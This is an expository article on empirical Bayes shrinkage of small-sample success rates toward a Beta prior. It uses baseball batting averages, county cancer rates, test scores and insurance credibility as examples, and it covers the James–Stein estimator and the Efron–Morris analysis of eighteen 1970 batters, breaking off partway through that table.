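# Empirical Bayes shrinkage of small-sample success rates toward a Beta prior, and when it improves forecasts

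## Why do success rates from small samples make poor forecasts?

Empirical Bayes shrinkage is a method for estimating many success rates at once. It suits forecasters with records for a few dozen or a few thousand similar things, such as baseball players, hospitals or online advertisements, when many of those records are short. The method moves each observed rate part of the way toward the group average, and the shorter the record, the larger the fraction of the distance the rate moves. The language of empirical Bayes comes from a 1956 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins, as Efron recounts in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (2023).

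After ten attempts, the success rate of a player, hospital or advertisement is usually a bad forecast of its future rate, and often worse than a guess that ignores the individual record. Forecasting from the observed rate alone, the obvious alternative to shrinkage, is sensible after a thousand attempts.

A *unit* is one of the things whose success rate the forecaster wants to know, and a *trial* is an occasion on which a unit either succeeds or fails. In baseball, the unit is a player, the trial is an at-bat (a turn at batting that counts toward the player's average) and the success is a hit. A "success" can also be a bad outcome, as in cancer statistics, where the units may be counties, the trials residents and the successes deaths. A unit with y successes in n trials has a *raw rate* of y/n. Its *true rate*, p, is the unknown probability of success on each trial. *In-Season Prediction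 of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) describes a batter's p as latent ability, which the batting average measures only imperfectly.

The usual link between the two is the binomial model. It assumes that the chance of success stays at p on every trial, and that the trials are independent, so that a success on one leaves the chance on the next unchanged. The probability of exactly y successes in n trials is then

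P(y) = [n! / (y! (n − y)!)] × p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y).

Neither assumption is exactly true of a batter, who faces different pitchers from one day to the next. But Brown checked them against the 2005 Major League season and found the model reasonably accurate over stretches of a month or longer.

Under this model, raw rates scatter around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of trials. A case study for the statistical software Stan uses this formula to explain why estimates grow less certain as the success rate rises toward 0.5. For a true rate of 0.30, the standard deviation is about 0.145 with 10 trials, 0.046 with 100, and 0.014 with 1,000. Ten times as many trials narrow the scatter only about threefold because n is under a square root.

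A standard deviation of 0.145 is very large for a rate of 0.30. A unit with that true rate has only a 27% chance of showing exactly 3 successes in 10 trials, a 15% chance of 5 or more, and a 15% chance of 1 or none. Among 100 units with this same true rate, on average about one will have a raw rate of 0.70 or higher and about three will have no successes. Anyone who read the raw rates as a ranking of ability would be mistaking chance for differences between the units.

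### Who ends up at the top and bottom of a list

Real lists mix long records with short ones, and ranking them by success rate puts many of the short ones at the top and bottom. The Variance Explained blog tutorial *Understanding empirical Bayes estimation (using baseball statistics)* ranks 9,256 baseball careers, excluding pitchers', by raw batting average. The five players at the top of its table have averages of 1.000 from one or two at-bats each, and the five at the bottom had no hits in one to nine at-bats each.

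Disease maps have the same problem. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, points out that the US counties with the lowest kidney-cancer rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, often next to each other. The low rates alone therefore don't show that rural life is healthy. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths falls in the lowest group, and a single death would put it among the highest. In Wainer's plot of rate against population, small counties range from 0 to 20 cases per 100,000, while large ones are all near 5.

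A map of real deaths can't quite rule out that small counties really are different. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, removed that possibility in a simulation. They kept the real county populations but drew every county's true kidney-cancer death rate from one distribution, regardless of size or place, and then generated deaths at random from those rates. The average county had 80,000 people, but the average among the tenth of counties with the highest raw rates was 16,000. To be in that top tenth, a county needed a raw rate of 11.2 per 100,000, more than twice the average true rate of 4.65. In a county of fewer than about 8,900 people, one death was enough. For this reason, the CDC, the US public health agency, advises caution with cancer rates for a single year, especially when they are based on few cases.

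People who look at only one end of a ranking can easily mistake the variability of small samples for a real difference in performance. In the 1990s, supporters of small schools observed that these schools were unusually common among the best performers. Foundations had already put large sums into breaking up big schools by the time Wainer and a colleague ranked 1,662 Pennsylvania schools by fifth-grade reading scores. Of the top 50 schools, 6 were among the smallest 3%, four times the share expected if size made no difference. But 9 of the bottom 50 were also among the smallest, and across all the schools there was essentially no relation between size and fifth-grade score. Test scores are averages rather than success rates, but their standard error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

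### Regression to the mean

Units with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* starts with a case of pure luck, in which 25 people each guess the outcomes of 12 coin flips. In a simulated run, one of them gets 10 right. The best forecast of that person's next score is 6, the same as for everyone else. If questions on world history replace half the flips, a high scorer has probably known some history and also guessed well. Only the knowledge carries over to a second test, so the best forecast lies between the first score and the average.

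Most records reflect both skill and luck. Lane reports data that Schall and Smith collected on the ten players with the highest batting averages of 1998. Seven of the ten did worse in 1999, and the group's average fell from 0.337 to 0.304. An average of 0.304 is still excellent, so skill accounted for much of the 1998 performance. The other three players improved, which is consistent with regression to the mean because it describes the group's average, not every player. Schall and Smith (2000) conclude in *Do baseball players regress toward the mean?* that performances exaggerate the differences in ability between players, and that moving performances toward the mean substantially improves predictions.

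This can happen even when the unit itself doesn't change. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) describes a calculation by the statistician Carl Morris for a baseball team that wins 58.5% of its games. Morris assumed that the team's ability would stay the same and still got a probability of 0.74 that it would do worse the following season. That was close to the fraction of division winners that declined between 1987 and 1996.

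People are quick to find other explanations for regression toward the mean. Lane retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was trying to teach flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. One instructor objected that, in his experience, cadets usually flew worse after he praised them and better after he screamed at them. But he had praised good manoeuvres and screamed after bad ones, so the next attempt would probably have been closer to the cadet's usual standard whatever he said.

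Stigler (1990) states the error in the raw forecast more exactly, using an idea from Francis Galton's work of the 1880s. Among all units with a true rate of 0.40, the raw rates average 0.40, but the true rates of all units with a raw rate of 0.40 need not average 0.40. A forecaster needs the second average, because the raw rate is known and the true rate is not. When most units have true rates below 0.40, a raw rate of 0.40 more often comes from a lucky unit with a lower true rate than from an unlucky unit with a higher one. Truman Kelley applied this idea in educational psychology in 1923, moving pupils' observed test scores toward the average to better estimate their true scores.

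### Bias, variance and three forecasts

The usual way to compare forecasts is by *squared error*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the true rate. A miss of 0.10 has a squared error of 0.01, four times that of a miss of 0.05.

Imagine that one unit could repeat its n trials many times over, giving the forecaster a slightly different record each time. The *bias* of a forecasting method is the gap between its average forecast and the true rate. Its *variance* is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average, in other words how much they jump about from one record to the next. The expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

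expected squared error = bias² + variance.

The raw rate is unbiased, so its error is all variance, p(1 − p)/n, which is large when n is small. The *grand mean*, the average rate over all units, can instead be used as the forecast for every unit. It hardly varies, but it is biased for any unit that differs from the average. A weighted average of the raw rate and the grand mean is a compromise between the two. The Stan case study calls the raw rate no pooling, the grand mean complete pooling, and the compromise partial pooling.

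Suppose the grand mean is 0.20 and a unit with a true rate of 0.30 has had 10 trials. The raw rate has an expected squared error of 0.021. The grand mean is always 0.10 too low, so its squared error is 0.010. A forecast halfway between them is 0.05 too low on average, which adds 0.0025 to its expected squared error, but its variance is only a quarter of the raw rate's, about 0.0053. The total is about 0.0078, lower than the error of either the raw rate or the grand mean. The table repeats the calculation for a unit exactly at the average and for one far above it, treating the grand mean as known.

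| True rate of the unit | Raw rate | Grand mean | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0160 | 0 | 0.0040 |
| 0.30 | 0.0210 | 0.0100 | 0.0078 |
| 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.0900 | 0.0288 |

For the unit at 0.50, the compromise is worse than the raw rate. A textbook chapter, *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, explains that the deliberate bias improves performance over the whole group at some risk to individual estimates. Whether shrinkage is worthwhile depends on how many units lie far from the average. The grand mean would be a perfect forecast if all the true rates were equal, but the raw rate would be hard to beat if they were scattered very widely.

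Batters' true success rates are fairly close together. The chapter uses partly artificial 1970 data on 18 players to compare three forecasts of the rest of the season, based on each player's first 90 at-bats. The squared errors add up to 0.0425 for the raw rates, 0.0266 for the grand mean and 0.0218 for a compromise between the two. Brown, using data on 567 real players, also found the raw rate less accurate than a single average for everybody.

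### Prior, posterior and the Beta distribution

The halfway point in the table was arbitrary. A principled compromise has to account for how true rates vary from unit to unit. The *prior* describes this variation as a probability distribution for a unit's true rate before seeing that unit's record. The *posterior* is the distribution after seeing the record. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible true rate by the probability that this rate would have produced the observed record, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

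In a toy population, half the units have a true success rate of 0.20 and half have 0.40, so each rate has a prior probability of 0.50. One unit succeeds in 5 of its 10 trials. The chance of that result is about 20% if the unit's true rate is 0.40 and less than 3% if it is 0.20. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that its true rate is 0.40 is about 0.88. Weighting the two rates by their posterior probabilities gives a forecast of 0.377. The raw rate of 0.50 is higher than the true rate of any unit in the population.

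Real populations have more than two kinds of unit, and the most convenient prior for success rates is the *Beta distribution*. It is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with height proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The two positive numbers α and β fix the shape, but two other quantities are easier to think with. The *prior mean*, m = α/(α + β), is the centre of the distribution. The *prior strength*, K = α + β, controls how tightly the true rates cluster around it: their standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(K + 1)). Here are two Beta distributions with the same mean of 0.30, where each mark stands for roughly 2% of the units:

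```
True rate     K = 10 (weak)      K = 100 (strong)
0.0 – 0.1     ###
0.1 – 0.2     ##########         #
0.2 – 0.3     ##############     #########################
0.3 – 0.4     ############       #######################
0.4 – 0.5     #######            #
0.5 – 0.6     ###
0.6 – 0.7     #
```

Under the weak prior, a true rate of 0.50 is uncommon but believable, so a good record is some evidence of a high true rate. Under the strong prior, such a rate almost never occurs, so 5 successes in 10 trials are almost certainly luck. The prior carries the same weight as K imaginary trials added to the unit's own record.

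In ordinary Bayesian practice, the analyst chooses a prior before seeing the data. *Empirical Bayes* instead estimates the prior from the data on all the units, then applies it to each one. Each unit therefore helps to set the prior that corrects it, but the Variance Explained tutorial argues that this circularity matters little when there are many units, because no single record has much influence on the result. The tutorial's 9,256 batting careers are enough. Its fitted prior has a mean of 0.259 and a strength of about 304 at-bats. With that prior, a batter with 4 hits in 10 at-bats gets a forecast of 0.264, below the 0.291 for a batter with 300 hits in 1,000.

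## How does a Beta prior turn a raw rate into a forecast?

Given a prior mean m and a prior strength K, a forecaster adds Km imaginary successes to the unit's y real ones and K imaginary trials to its n real ones, then divides total successes by total trials. Suppose m is 0.30 and K is 40, so the prior adds 12 successes and 28 failures to every record. A unit with 6 successes in 10 trials then gets a forecast of 18/50, or 0.36. A unit with 60 successes in 100 trials has the same raw rate, but its forecast is 72/140, about 0.514.

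### The posterior

The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule. In terms of m and K, the height of the Beta prior at a true rate p is proportional to p^(Km − 1) × (1 − p)^(K(1 − m) − 1). The binomial probability of the unit's record is proportional to p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y), since the factor that counts the possible orders of successes and failures is the same for every p. Multiplying the two just adds the exponents:

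posterior ∝ p^(y + Km − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − y + K(1 − m) − 1).

This is another Beta distribution, with α = y + Km and β = n − y + K(1 − m). Its mean, α/(α + β), is the shrunken rate:

shrunken rate = (y + Km)/(n + K).

Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026) give the same derivation in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* and note that the posterior mean is the best forecast under squared error. The peak of the posterior, which is the most probable true rate, is slightly different. For the unit with 6 successes in 10 trials, the peak is 17/48, or about 0.354, and has a slightly larger expected squared error than the mean.

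Statisticians call the Beta distribution *conjugate* to the binomial because updating a Beta prior on binomial data gives a Beta posterior. The tutorial *Derivations and Conjugate Priors (proportions)* points out a practical benefit, which is that the posterior from one batch of data can serve as the prior for the next. If the unit with 6 successes in 10 trials goes on to succeed in 54 of its next 90, updating in two steps gives the same 0.514 as updating once on all 100 trials.

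The values of m and K have to come from outside the unit's own record. Nguyen and colleagues show that a forecaster who has only one unit, and picks the prior that makes its record most probable, just gets the raw rate back. For 6 successes in 10 trials, the probability of the record approaches its upper limit only as the prior closes in on 0.60 and K grows without bound, and the forecast in that limit is 0.60.

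### What K measures

The same forecast can be written as a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean:

shrunken rate = [n/(n + K)] × (y/n) + [K/(n + K)] × m.

With K = 40, the raw rate gets a weight of 0.20 after 10 trials and 0.71 after 100. A unit's raw rate and the population mean get equal weight when the number of trials, n, equals K.

K can also be read as a ratio of noise to spread. Pick a unit at random and let it make one trial, scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of that score is m(1 − m), or 0.21 in the example. Some of it is luck: a unit with true rate p has a variance of p(1 − p) from trial to trial, and the average of this over all units is E[p(1 − p)]. The remainder is the spread V, the variance of the true rates themselves. For a Beta distribution, V = m(1 − m)/(K + 1), which leaves m(1 − m) × K/(K + 1) for luck. Dividing the second by the first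 gives

K = E[p(1 − p)]/V.

In the example, V is 0.0051, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.072. Luck accounts for the other 0.2049, and the ratio of luck to V is 40. Variance Explained fitted a prior worth 304 at-bats to batters, which implies that their true averages have a standard deviation of only about 0.025.

The two variances also determine each forecast's average squared error. This error is E[p(1 − p)]/n for the raw rate and V for the grand mean. For the shrunken rate it is V × K/(n + K), which is smaller than either. The table assumes the forecaster knows m and K.

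| Trials (n) | Weight on raw rate | Forecast if raw rate is 0.60 | Error of raw rate | Error of grand mean | Error of shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.0205 | 0.0051 | 0.0041 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.514 | 0.0020 | 0.0051 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.588 | 0.0002 | 0.0051 | 0.0002 |

With 10 trials, the grand mean alone provides most of the improvement over the raw rate, and adding the individual records cuts the remaining error by only a fifth. At 40 trials, the raw rate and the grand mean are equally accurate, and combining them halves the error. By 1,000 trials, combining them is almost no more accurate than using the raw rate alone.

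### Does the distribution have to be a Beta?

No real population follows a Beta distribution exactly, but this matters less for a point forecast than one might expect. The same formula gives the best *linear* forecast (a fixed fraction of the raw rate plus a constant) whatever the distribution of the true rates.

Let w be the weight on the raw rate and 1 − w the weight on m, which keeps the forecasts right on average. The forecast's error then has two parts. One is w times the luck in the raw rate, and the other is (1 − w) times the distance between m and the unit's true rate. Luck averages zero whatever the true rate is, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their mean squares add:

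average squared error = w² × E[p(1 − p)]/n + (1 − w)² × V.

The total is smallest where a small change in w changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so w × E[p(1 − p)]/n = (1 − w) × V. Solving for w gives n/(n + K), with K = E[p(1 − p)]/V as before. This derivation requires only the mean and spread of the distribution, not its shape. Robbins (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Empirical Bayes Estimation*, calls this the "linear" approach, in contrast to the "general" approach, where the forecast can be any function of the record.

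In the toy population where half the units have a true rate of 0.20 and half have 0.40, knowing the shape of the population would barely improve forecasts from 10 trials, even though that shape is far from a Beta curve. The population's mean is 0.30, its variance is 0.01, and K is 0.20/0.01 = 20. For 5 successes in 10 trials, the linear formula gives 0.367, while the exact posterior mean is 0.377. Over all possible records of 10 trials, the formula's average squared error is 0.0067, only about 2% above the 0.0065 of the exact calculation. But the formula can give forecasts outside the range of true rates. A unit with 10 successes in 10 trials gets a forecast of 0.533, although no unit has a true rate above 0.40. The formula also does worse relative to the exact calculation as records get longer. With 100 trials, a forecaster who knew about the two groups could nearly always tell which one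 a unit belonged to, and the linear formula's error would be about four times as large as the exact one's.

Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, states a theorem that among all distributions of true rates with a given mean and variance, the Beta is the least favourable for the forecaster. If the true rates do follow a Beta distribution, no rule has a lower average error than the formula. If they follow some other distribution, a curved rule may do better, but the formula's point forecasts still have exactly the average error the forecaster expected, provided that m and V are right.

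### The same formula in testing and insurance

Psychologists and actuaries both use this weighted average under other names. In educational testing it is called Kelley's regressed score, which is the pupil's observed score times the test's reliability, plus the group mean times one minus the reliability. *Reliability* is the fraction of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) derives the formula as a linear regression of true scores on observed scores. *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes* (Brennan and Lee, 2006) gives the reliability of a test of k questions as k/(k + α + β) when true scores follow a Beta distribution and the errors are binomial, and credits this result to a 1968 book by Lord and Novick. If each question is treated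 as a trial, this is n/(n + K).

The weight also equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the test. If every unit in the running example made two separate sets of 10 trials, the raw rates from the two sets would have a correlation of only 0.20.

Brennan and Lee also found that regressed scores are the wrong choice for estimating how often pupils would get the same pass-or-fail result on two versions of a test. In one simulated population, with 20 questions and a pass mark of 9, the correct answer was 77.5%. Treating raw scores as the true scores gave 80.2%, and treating regressed scores as the true scores gave 74.9%, because raw scores are more spread out than true scores and regressed scores are less spread out. In the running example with 10 trials, the standard deviation is 0.072 for the true rates, 0.160 for the raw rates and 0.032 for the shrunken rates. Shrunken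 rates are therefore good forecasts for individual units but understate how much the units differ.

Ty Cobb, who had the highest lifetime batting average in baseball, batted over 0.400 in three seasons. To investigate whether his true rate was ever that high, Morris shrank each of Cobb's 24 season averages toward a smooth curve fitted to his whole career. The highest shrunken average was 0.392, in 1911. Yet Morris put the probability that Cobb's true rate reached 0.400 in at least one season at about 88%, because each season's true rate could easily be somewhat higher than its shrunken average.

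Insurers face this problem when they set a premium for a customer with a short history of claims. In the basic rule given by the textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, the new premium is a weighted average of the customer's own claims experience and the old premium. Actuaries call the weight on the customer's own experience the *credibility factor*, and Morris traces its use in setting rates to a 1918 paper by Whitney. Bühlmann's *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967) was early work connecting it with Bayesian estimation. Bühlmann wanted a method that didn't require insurers to sort their customers into classes of identical risks first. In the Bühlmann model, the credibility factor after n years is n/(n + K), where K is the average year-to-year variance of one customer's claims divided by the variance of expected claims between customers. The argument for the best linear forecast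 needs only means and variances, so it applies to successes as well as to amounts of money.

### Forecasting the next results

Forecasters often want to predict a future count, such as how many of the next 20 trials will succeed. The expected number is 20 times the shrunken rate. A range around it has to allow for luck in the future trials and also for uncertainty about the unit's true rate. Averaging the binomial probabilities over the posterior takes care of both, and the result is the *beta-binomial distribution*. If the posterior is Beta(a, b), the probability of exactly x successes in the next t trials is

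P(x) = [t!/(x! (t − x)!)] × B(a + x, b + t − x)/B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a Beta curve equal to one. The mean is tμ, where μ = a/(a + b), and the variance is

tμ(1 − μ) × (a + b + t)/(a + b + 1).

The first part of the variance is the binomial variance for a known true rate. The fraction after it accounts for uncertainty about that rate.

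The unit with 6 successes in 10 trials has the posterior Beta(18, 32). In its next 20 trials it should have 7.2 successes on average, with about a 96% probability of 3 to 12 successes. The chance that it matches or exceeds its earlier raw rate, with 12 or more successes, is about 5%. Treating 0.36 as the known true rate would give a binomial forecast with a similar 95% range of 3 to 11. The two forecasts differ much more over the next 100 trials, where the standard deviation of the count is 8.2 under the beta-binomial and 4.8 under the binomial. The beta-binomial also accounts for error in the forecast rate, which doesn't average out over many trials as luck does.

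### Why these ranges are too narrow

The posterior also gives a range for the true rate. For the same unit, 95% of Beta(18, 32) lies between about 0.23 and 0.50. This range would be right if the forecaster knew that m was 0.30 and K was 40. But empirical Bayes estimates both, and with few units the estimates may be poor. Treating them as exact ignores that uncertainty, so the range is too narrow.

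Morris proposed a correction for the case in which every unit has the same number of trials and the raw rates are roughly normal. Let S be the sampling variance of a raw rate, E[p(1 − p)]/n, let B be the weight on the prior mean, K/(n + K), and let N be the number of units. When the forecaster shrinks toward an estimated average, the corrected variance is

S(1 − B) + S × B/N + [2/(N − 3)] × B² × (y/n − m)².

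The first term is the usual posterior variance. The second allows for error in the estimated mean, and the third for error in the estimated amount of shrinkage. The third term is larger for units whose raw rates are far from the mean, because the same error in shrinkage changes their forecasts more.

A rough calculation for the unit with 6 successes in 10 trials shows that the correction matters when there are few units. With 500 units, the standard deviation rises only from 0.064 to 0.066. With 20 units, it rises to 0.108, mostly because of the third term, and the 95% range runs from about 0.15 to 0.57.

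Even with this allowance, the ranges can be much shorter than those from raw rates. Morris computed 95% ranges for the season averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 at-bats. His ranges were 37% shorter than the standard ones and contained all 18 averages, while the standard ones missed only Thurman Munson's. Munson started badly but finished at 0.318. His standard range ran from 0.046 to 0.304, and his empirical Bayes range from 0.152 to 0.320. Morris had no formal proof that the method always reaches its stated *coverage*, the proportion of ranges that contain the true value, but the numerical evidence suggested that any shortfall would be negligible if the model was right.

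His model assumes that true rates are normally distributed, and this assumption matters far more for ranges than for point forecasts. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that if the true values follow some other distribution, the coverage of nominal 95% ranges of this kind can be as low as 74%. Having more units doesn't fix this, because the error comes from the assumed shape, not from the estimates of m and K. Coverage can fall furthest when shrinkage is heavy. Their rule of thumb is that it falls by less than five percentage points if the weight on the raw estimate is at least 0.3. In the running example, a unit needs 18 trials to reach that weight, so the units with 10 trials fall short.

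Armstrong and colleagues keep the shrunken estimate at the centre and widen the range around it. Shrinkage biases each estimate by an unknown amount, but the data show how large these biases are on average. Among all distributions of true values consistent with that average, they find the one that would cause the most misses and make the range wide enough to reach its intended coverage even in that case. Their recommended version also uses an estimate of how heavy the distribution's tails are. If the true values are in fact normally distributed, the range is at most about 11% longer than the standard empirical Bayes range whenever the weight on the raw estimate is 0.1 or more. In simulations with normal errors, the lowest average coverage of these ranges was about 92%, against 79% for the standard ones.

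The formulas assume roughly normal errors, which is doubtful for a success rate from 10 trials, although Armstrong and colleagues outline an extension to other kinds of data. In a test on simulated counts in *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026), the robust ranges were clearly shorter than the standard exact ones but still wider than necessary.

A forecaster with many units could instead estimate the whole distribution of true values and read the ranges from it. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, does this for normal data and finds coverage close to the nominal level in simulations, even when the true values are far from normally distributed. But Xie also proves that the endpoints of such a range are much harder to estimate than the posterior mean. As units are added, the error in the posterior mean falls quickly,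 while the error in the endpoints falls only with the logarithm of the number of units.

All these methods aim for the right coverage on average across units, but coverage can vary widely from one unit to the next. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) shows that the coverage of a Bayesian range for a proportion depends on the number of trials, the true rate and how far that rate lies from the prior's centre. In the running example with 10 trials, the 95% range almost always contains the true rate of a unit whose true rate is 0.30. For a rare unit whose true rate is 0.50, the range contains it only when the unit has at least 7 successes, which happens 17% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues find that the units with too little coverage are largely those whose raw rates would have been better forecasts than their shrunken rates.

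## What did James, Stein, Efron and Morris show, and does it hold for success rates?

The case for shrinkage so far assumes that the true rates come from a population whose mean and spread the forecaster knows. In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein proved a result that doesn't need this assumption. When measurements have normally distributed errors, shrinkage can lower the total expected error whatever the true values are. This result doesn't hold for success rates, although shrinkage can still work very well on them.

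Robbins was working on a related problem in the same years. In papers from 1951 and 1956, he wanted to show that people who face the same kind of problem many times could do as well as someone who knew the prior. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* treats his work and Stein's as two halves of one post-war effort, though statisticians didn't see the connection immediately. Robbins' theory was for studies with a great many units, which were rare in the 1950s. Stein's method works on much smaller data sets and had more practical influence.

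### The theorem

Stein proved in 1956 that an improvement on the raw measurements exists, and in 1961 he and his student Willard James published a simple formula for one. Suppose there are N unknown true values, θ₁ to θ_N, and one measurement of each, x₁ to x_N. The measurements are independent, and each has a normal distribution centred on its true value, with the same known variance σ². The forecaster picks a target T before seeing the data. The James–Stein estimate of each true value is

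T + [1 − (N − 2)σ²/Q] × (xᵢ − T),

where Q is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − T)² over all N measurements. The theorem is that with three or more true values, the expected total squared error of these estimates is lower than that of the raw measurements, for every possible set of true values. Statisticians call a method *inadmissible* if some other method is never worse and sometimes better. Raw measurements of normal means are admissible for one or two means and inadmissible for three or more, as Bhagwat, Strawderman and George (2026), in *Proper Bayes minimax multiple shrinkage estimation*, recount.

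A forecaster often has no good target. In 1962, Dennis Lindley suggested using the average of the measurements. Because the target is then estimated from the data, N − 3 replaces N − 2 in the formula, and the theorem holds only for four or more true values.

How much the estimates improve depends on how close the true values are to the target. The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of Nσ². Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper limit for the James–Stein estimates:

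Nσ² − (N − 2)²σ⁴/[(N − 2)σ² + Σ(θᵢ − T)²].

With ten measurements and σ = 1, the raw measurements have an expected total squared error of 10. The James–Stein estimate's expected total is 2 if all ten true values equal the target, at most 6.4 if each is 1 away from it, and at most 9.94 if each is 10 away. It is always lower than the raw total, but with a bad target the improvement can be too small to notice.

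The theorem also applies only to the total squared error across all units. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4.00. Shrinking toward zero cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the error for the tenth value, from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris note that shrinkage can raise a single unit's expected error to as much as N/4 times that of its raw measurement, where N is the number of units.

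### Why it takes three

Measurement error makes values look more spread out than they are. If T is 0, the sum of the squared measurements is on average Nσ² larger than the sum of the squared true values. Stigler thinks this observation led Stein to his result, since it suggests pulling the measurements inward to compensate.

The proof shows how far to pull them. Take T = 0 and σ = 1, and consider the estimates (1 − c/Q)xᵢ for some constant c. For any estimate eᵢ, simple algebra gives

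(eᵢ − θᵢ)² = (xᵢ − eᵢ)² − (xᵢ − θᵢ)² + 2(eᵢ − θᵢ)(xᵢ − θᵢ).

Now add this up over all the units and take expected values. The first term becomes c² × E(1/Q), because each estimate moves by cxᵢ/Q. The second becomes −N. The third is twice the sum of the covariances between the estimates and their measurements. For normal errors, integration by parts shows that each covariance equals the average rate at which eᵢ changes as xᵢ changes. Those rates add up to N − c(N − 2)/Q. The 2 is there because raising one measurement also raises Q, which weakens the shrinkage. Putting the three terms together gives

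expected total squared error = N − [2c(N − 2) − c²] × E(1/Q).

The true values affect only E(1/Q), which is always positive. So the estimates beat the raw measurements whenever the bracket is positive, which is when c is between 0 and 2(N − 2). The bracket is largest at c = N − 2, the James–Stein choice. With two measurements, that range is empty, so no positive c helps.

Stigler's distinction between predicting measurements from true values and predicting true values from measurements also helps explain Lindley's version visually. On a plot of true values against measurements, each kind of prediction has its own best-fitting line. With only two points, the lines are identical because both pass through both points. With three or more, they generally differ, and shrinkage approximates the line a forecaster needs, which predicts true values from measurements.

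### The empirical Bayes reading

James and Stein derived their formula without assuming anything about where the true values came from. In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris showed that an empirical Bayesian would use the same formula. Suppose the true values have a normal distribution with mean T and variance V. The best estimate puts a weight of σ²/(V + σ²) on T and the rest on the measurement. For success rates, where σ² is E[p(1 − p)]/n, that weight is the familiar K/(n + K).

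The forecaster doesn't know V but can gauge it from Q, because the measurements scatter around T with a variance of V + σ². An unbiased estimate of σ²/(V + σ²) is (N − 2)σ²/Q, and substituting it gives the James–Stein formula. Because the weight is estimated, the average error over such a population is 1 + 2σ²/(NV) times that of a forecaster who knows V. When V equals σ², this is 20% more with ten units and 2% more with a hundred.

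When the measurements lie very close together, the weight (N − 2)σ²/Q can exceed 1, and the formula moves each measurement past the target. Capping the weight at 1 prevents this and further lowers the total expected error for every set of true values.

The theorem holds even if the units are unrelated, which is why people call it Stein's paradox. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss estimating the batting averages of 18 players together with the share of foreign cars in Chicago. The players average 0.265, and 40% of a sample of cars are foreign. Shrinking toward the common average lowers the estimate for foreign cars below 40%. But a forecaster who had counted domestic cars would have lowered their share below 60%, and the two estimates would add up to less than 100%. The theorem covers both choices because it concerns the expected total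 error, and it gives no reason to think that baseball is informative about cars. A forecaster still needs some reason to expect the true values to be close together. For the batters alone, counting outs instead of hits for every player changes nothing.

### Eighteen batters

By the early 1970s, few people were using the method on real data. Efron and Morris recall that in 1972 the statistician John Tukey estimated that a related method of Lindley's would probably reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice. To measure the improvement from their own method, Efron and Morris needed a case in which the true values, or something close to them, would later become known.

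Efron and Morris chose batting averages from the start of the 1970 season, which they could compare with the same players' averages over the rest of it. The formula requires equal variances, so every player had to have the same number of at-bats. The sample was not random, but the only player they picked deliberately was Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter who they expected would make the test harder for shrinkage. The *New York Times* of April 26 listed him with 45 at-bats, and the other 17 players were all the others listed with 45 in that edition or the May 3 one.

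The variance of a raw rate depends on the true rate, unlike the variance of the measurements in the theorem. Efron and Morris dealt with this by replacing each raw rate y/n with √n × arcsin(2y/n − 1). With 45 at-bats, the standard deviation of the transformed value is within 0.036 of 1 for any true rate between 0.15 and 0.85. On this scale, the formula gave the average a weight of 0.791, so each player's estimate kept only 0.209 of its original distance from the average. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and moved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players closer to their later averages.

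Two years later, Efron and Morris presented the test to a wider audience in Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977), this time without the transformation. Kurz (2019), in *Stein's Paradox and What Partial Pooling Can Do For You*, reconstructs the calculation. The grand mean is 0.265, and the sampling variance is about 0.265 × 0.735/45 = 0.00433. The squared distances of the raw rates from the grand mean add up to 0.0824. The weight on the grand mean is therefore 15 × 0.00433/0.0824 = 0.788, which leaves a multiplier of 0.212:

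shrunken rate = 0.265 + 0.212 × (raw rate − 0.265).

Setting 45/(45 + K) equal to 0.212 gives a prior strength of about 167 at-bats.

| Player | Hits in 45 | Raw rate | Shrunken rate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 18 | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 17 | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| F. Howard | 16 | 0.356 | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 15 | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| Berry | 14 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.273 |
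| Spencer | 14 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.270 |
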